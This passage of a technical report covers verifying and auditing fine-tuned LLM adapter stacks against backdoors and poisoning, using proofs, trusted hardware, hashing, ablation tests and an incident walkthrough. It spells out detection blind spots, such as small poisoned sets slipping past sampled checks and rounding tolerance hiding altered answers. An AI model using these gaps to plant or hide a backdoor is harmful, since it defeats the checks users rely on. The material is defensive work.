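| Question | Evidence | A failure the other evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Was the adapter trained as claimed? | A cryptographic proof of the training, or a re-run of parts of it | A contractor trains on extra examples and declares none of them |
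| Is the recorded stack the one running? | Hashes checked as the model loads, with signed evidence from the hardware | A server loads last month's adapter or a different scaling factor |
| Does that stack behave acceptably? | Tests of the complete stack and of parts of it | The firm trains correctly on poisoned data |

### Proving how an adapter was trained

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply such proofs to LoRA training. Before training, the trainer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, the hash of the starting weights and the hash of a manifest that fixes the settings, the preprocessing code and the rule for choosing examples. For every training step, the trainer then proves that:

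1. each example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset;
2. the loss and gradients follow from those examples and the current weights, within a stated rounding error;
3. the optimiser applied the declared update to the adapter and left the frozen weights alone.

Each proof contains a hash of the weights before and after the step, so nobody can drop or insert a step unnoticed. Software folds the proofs into a single proof, which a customer can check without seeing any of the data.

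On a server with four large GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was 4.1 MB and took about 0.18 seconds to check. One pass through the larger training set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another at rank 8 would take about 15 hours. The arithmetic required for the proofs also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 2% to 3%.

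These times need independent confirmation. The paper doesn't name the base model, and the time required depends heavily on model size. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof system that added as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to generate a single token. A training step processes thousands of tokens and also computes gradients.

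Even a flawless proof of training would not show that the data was free of poison. If 25 of the committed examples contain a trigger and the attacker's answer, the trainer can compute the correct gradients and updates from them, and the proof will be valid even though the training produced a backdoor. The proof would also be valid if the starting weights were poisoned, because it begins from their hash.

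Akgül and colleagues also let the manifest limit how many examples of each category the trainer may use, and no run broke those limits. But the limits depend on tags, so a poisoned example tagged "general" counts as general. A proof could exclude Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction only if the trainer had no control over the random numbers used in training.

The proof does rule out undeclared training. It failed when the researchers secretly changed the learning rate or another optimiser setting. After an incident, the commitment also establishes which dataset investigators have to search.

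### Checking the work in trusted hardware

A less computationally demanding approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The processor hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed hash is called an attestation. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash.

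An attestation that covers only the program doesn't identify the weights, so the attested program could load the wrong adapter. For an adapter stack, the program has to hash the base model, the adapters and the manifest, and include those hashes in what the hardware signs. It also has to take the adapters' order and scaling factors from that manifest.

Large models don't fit well in these environments. Jin and colleagues used one with 16 GB of memory, about as much as the weights alone of an 8-billion-parameter model take up. Training even a much smaller image model entirely inside it took 31 times as long as normal. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and checks samples of the work afterwards.

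AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a group of neighbouring layers over a group of consecutive steps. For each block, the provider stores the inputs and outputs and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks to check, and the trusted environment reloads their stored inputs, repeats the computation and compares the results with the stored outputs. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the checks form a chain that starts from the customer's own data and a base-model hash that the provider published before the contract.

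| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time, full fine-tuning | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Extra time, LoRA training | 16–17% | 13–14% |
| Extra time, answering a request | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage for 2,048 LoRA training examples | 115–118 GB | 151–152 GB |
| Time to check one LoRA block | 34 s | 41 s |

Storage is the main obstacle. At the Llama rate, 20,000 training examples would need more than a terabyte. Checking everything is also slow. With the default settings, 2,048 examples produce about 130 blocks, and checking them in sequence would take over an hour, while the LoRA training took less than a minute. Several machines can share the checks, and a firm that releases once a month would have time to run them all.

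Most customers would check only a sample. If a provider tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a random share π of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

Jin and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, which fill at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. Checking 10% of all entry blocks would expose the attack about 90% of the time. A smaller attack is harder to catch. The 25 examples that were enough for Lelle's backdoor fit into two batches of 16, which fit into one block, so a 10% sample would catch them only 10% of the time. Entry blocks are a small part of the grid, so a cautious customer should check all of them.

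Editing weights directly leaves even fewer traces. In one test, researchers planted backdoors by changing four layers, which affected two blocks. Checking either block clearly revealed the change, but a random 10% sample of blocks would include at least one of them only 19% of the time. The customer also has to keep the choice of blocks secret until the provider has sent every hash.

Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so each check has to allow a small error. In checks of training, that allowance was far smaller than any weight change that planted a working backdoor. In checks of the model's answers, the allowance with the common 16-bit format bfloat16 was large enough for an attacker to alter an answer undetected, so the researchers recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory.

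AFTUNE assumes that the hardware is sound and that the customer supplies the training data. "Data poisoning" in its results means that the provider altered that data after the customer hashed it. None of its checks detect poison that was already in the customer's files.

### Checking the copy on the GPU

Software usually checks a model's hash on the main processor and then copies the weights to a GPU. An attacker who controls the machine can change the weights between the check and their use. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose computing the hashes on the GPU that will run the model. Their design arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, so after an update the GPU has to rehash only the parts that changed.

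By one estimate, hashing a 100 GB model on the CPU can take several minutes. That delay is a burden for an operator who starts servers all day, but it hardly matters for one who releases a smaller model once a month.

The stronger security claim depends on hardware that wasn't yet available when the paper was written. According to the paper, faster hashing worked on existing GPUs, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking had to wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which is meant to extend the protected environment from the processor to the GPU. Without it, software on a compromised machine could report a false result. The design is also secure only if the processor, the GPU and the services that issue certificates and timestamps can be trusted.

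Spoczynski and Melara point out that a check on a LoRA model has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. If the adapter is merged into the base model during loading, the merged weights exist only in memory, so the operator has to hash them there and compare the result with the hash in the manifest. This requires the merge to produce exactly the same bits every time.

### Two adapters that failed a basic audit

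Some problems are visible before any of these methods are needed. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applied two checks to six public adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each adapter's settings file had to name exactly that base model, and the total size of the adapter's weight change, including the scaling factor, had to exceed 1.0.

Two adapters failed. One, advertised for coding, had a weight change of size 0.02 and barely changed the model's answers. The other was listed as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its settings file specified Llama-3. Its weight change had a size of about 46, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four accepted adapters.

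The researchers measured the harm by adding the rejected adapters to a merge of the other four and testing the result on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 without adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four accepted adapters, merged | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| The four plus the empty adapter | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| The four plus the adapter for Llama-3 | 38.1% | 40.9% |
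| The four plus both | 36.7% | 42.7% |

The adapter for Llama-3 caused nearly all the damage. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to its mismatch with the base model, but they didn't test the adapter on Llama-3 itself. The adapter was also almost three times as large as any other, so its size or its training could have caused part of the damage.

Running a few prompts would not have exposed the problem. On ten short prompts, the KL divergence between the models with and without this adapter was 0.10, compared with 0.42 for the accepted mathematics adapter, so a firm relying on that test would have worried more about the mathematics adapter. Checking the settings file revealed the problem at once, and the same check would flag an old adapter that the coding firm had moved to a new base model.

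The merging results favour caution about adding adapters at full strength. In the main run, adding the four accepted adapters at full strength cut the mathematics score from 70.7% to 60.3%. Halving the strength of each adapter first kept the score at 70.5%, and Ties-Merging kept it at 71.2%. Both methods still lost some programming ability, scoring 56.1% and 54.3%. The researchers tested three of the accepted adapters alone on mathematics, and none clearly improved the score, so halving may have preserved it only because the model stayed closer to the original.

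The researchers kept the data for making choices apart from the data for reporting results. They used 50 training problems to probe the merged model, another 200 to choose settings, and the 1,319 test problems for the final scores. The probe removed the adapters' changes from one of the model's 32 transformer blocks at a time, which lowered the score for 14 blocks and raised it for 12. With 50 problems, each one changes the score by two percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The separation is still worth copying, because a firm that tunes an alarm threshold on its test prompts will overestimate how well the alarm works.

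They also ran the two checks on 80 adapters found by searching a public hub, and only six passed. Many of the other 74 were probably sound but made for another version of the model, so the result shows how easily a user can pick the wrong file, not how many files are defective.

Aharon and colleagues did not test for backdoors, which they call "an orthogonal safety problem". A poisoned adapter would pass both checks if it were made for the right base model and its weight change were of ordinary size.

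### Testing with adapters removed one at a time

The audited stack can still misbehave in ways that no single adapter does, as Ding showed with colluding pairs. A stack of n adapters has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, which is 31 for five adapters and 1,023 for ten.

A firm can learn a good deal from far fewer. For five adapters, it can test the complete stack, each adapter alone and the stack with each adapter removed in turn, which makes 11 combinations. For ten adapters it makes 21. The pattern of results helps to locate the cause:

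| Cause of the bad behaviour | Each adapter alone | One adapter removed from the stack |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned adapter | Appears with that adapter | Stops when that adapter is removed |
| Two adapters that are harmful only together | Never appears | Stops when either is removed |
| Two adapters with the same backdoor | Appears with either | Never stops |
| A poisoned adapter that another one suppresses | Appears with the poisoned one | Starts when the suppressing one is removed |

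The 11 tests cannot identify every cause. If any two of three adapters are enough to cause the behaviour, each is harmless alone and removing one changes nothing. The complete stack still shows the behaviour, so the firm knows to test the ten pairs. If either of two other adapters can suppress a harmful pair, all 11 combinations look clean. That pair matters only if the firm runs it without either suppressing adapter, so the firm should also test every combination it serves.

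The tests also have to include possible triggers. Testing each of the 60 prompts from Lelle's behavioural test once with each of its 21 phrases and once unchanged takes 1,320 runs per combination, or 14,520 for 11 combinations and 40,920 for all 31.

The firm needs the separate adapter files for this audit and must keep each scaling factor at the value used in the live stack. If the firm trained one adapter on top of another, a drop in quality after removing the lower one is not evidence of poisoning.

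### An incident: merged in cycle 2, discovered in cycle 5

Suppose that a researcher reports that the documentation adapter the coding firm downloaded contains a backdoor, and publishes the adapter's hash and the trigger. The firm's manifests show what it did with the file:

| Cycle | What the firm did | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained its coding adapter on the original base model | Made before the download |
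| 2 | Merged the documentation adapter into the base, then trained the coding adapter on the result | Contains the poisoned change |
| 3 | Trained the coding adapter further on the same merged base | Contains the poisoned change |
| 4 | Did the same, and trained a small model on release 3's answers | Release 4 contains it; the small model may have learned it |
| 5 | Trained the coding adapter further | Contains the poisoned change |

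A search for the reported hash finds only the cycle 2 manifest, which lists the adapter as an input to the merge. That manifest also gives the hash of the merged base, and a search for that hash finds releases 3, 4 and 5. The small model shares no weights with them, so the firm can find that model only if it recorded where the training answers came from.

The training data needs the same treatment. The firm collected the cycle 2 data while release 1 was in use and the cycle 3 data while release 2 was in use, so data from cycle 3 onward may include patches that a poisoned model helped to write.

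The firm first rolls back from release 5 to release 1, after checking release 1's hash and testing it with the published trigger. The rollback takes minutes but loses four months of improvements.

Loading the original base model and attaching the coding adapter from cycle 5 may not give the firm a lasting repair. This would remove the documentation adapter completely, but the coding adapter was trained with the backdoor in place, partly on suspect data, so it may have learned some of the same behaviour. A low attack success rate (ASR) would not rule this out, because the backdoor might only be dormant.

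It is safer for the firm to rebuild from the original base and the cycle 1 coding adapter, then train on the data from cycles 2 to 5. Suppose this data contains 5,000 examples, 700 of which include code from releases 2 to 4. The firm can drop those 700 or review them for the attacker's line. LoRA training is cheap, so the review will probably cost more than the computing. If the later releases had added little, the firm could stay on release 1.

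Knowing the trigger makes the retesting much more informative than a routine audit:

1. Test releases 2 to 5 with the trigger, so that customers learn which versions were dangerous. Release 1 serves as the unpoisoned control.
2. Test the small model in the same way, and withdraw it if its ASR is above the control's.
3. Test the rebuilt release on at least 300 triggered prompts. If none succeeds, the true ASR is below about 1% with 95% confidence.
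4. Repeat the ordinary quality tests and the tests with adapters removed, since the stack has changed.
5. Replace any drift baseline saved from releases 2 to 5, and recalibrate any weight detector that used those releases as clean examples.

The firm also has to search the code that releases 2 to 5 wrote, because repairing the model will not remove vulnerabilities already in customers' products. It should mark the old log entries as withdrawn rather than delete them, because they record the lineage that made the investigation possible.

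### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. These duties would not normally apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

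The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Six months of logs is too little to trace a persistent backdoor. A firm that discovered a poisoned adapter a year after downloading it could already have deleted the logs from the first affected releases. It makes more sense to keep each release's manifest and saved weights for as long as any descendant of that release is in use.

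The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Someone who makes such a change to another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment aren't substantial modifications. A provider that retrains every month therefore has good reason to describe the process in advance, including the limits on data, scaling factors and merging.

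Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A monthly LoRA update uses a tiny fraction of that.

In April 2026, US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance still covers conventional models but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses a fine-tuned language model to write code or answer customers therefore has to set its own rules for validating each retrained version, under its general duty to manage risk.
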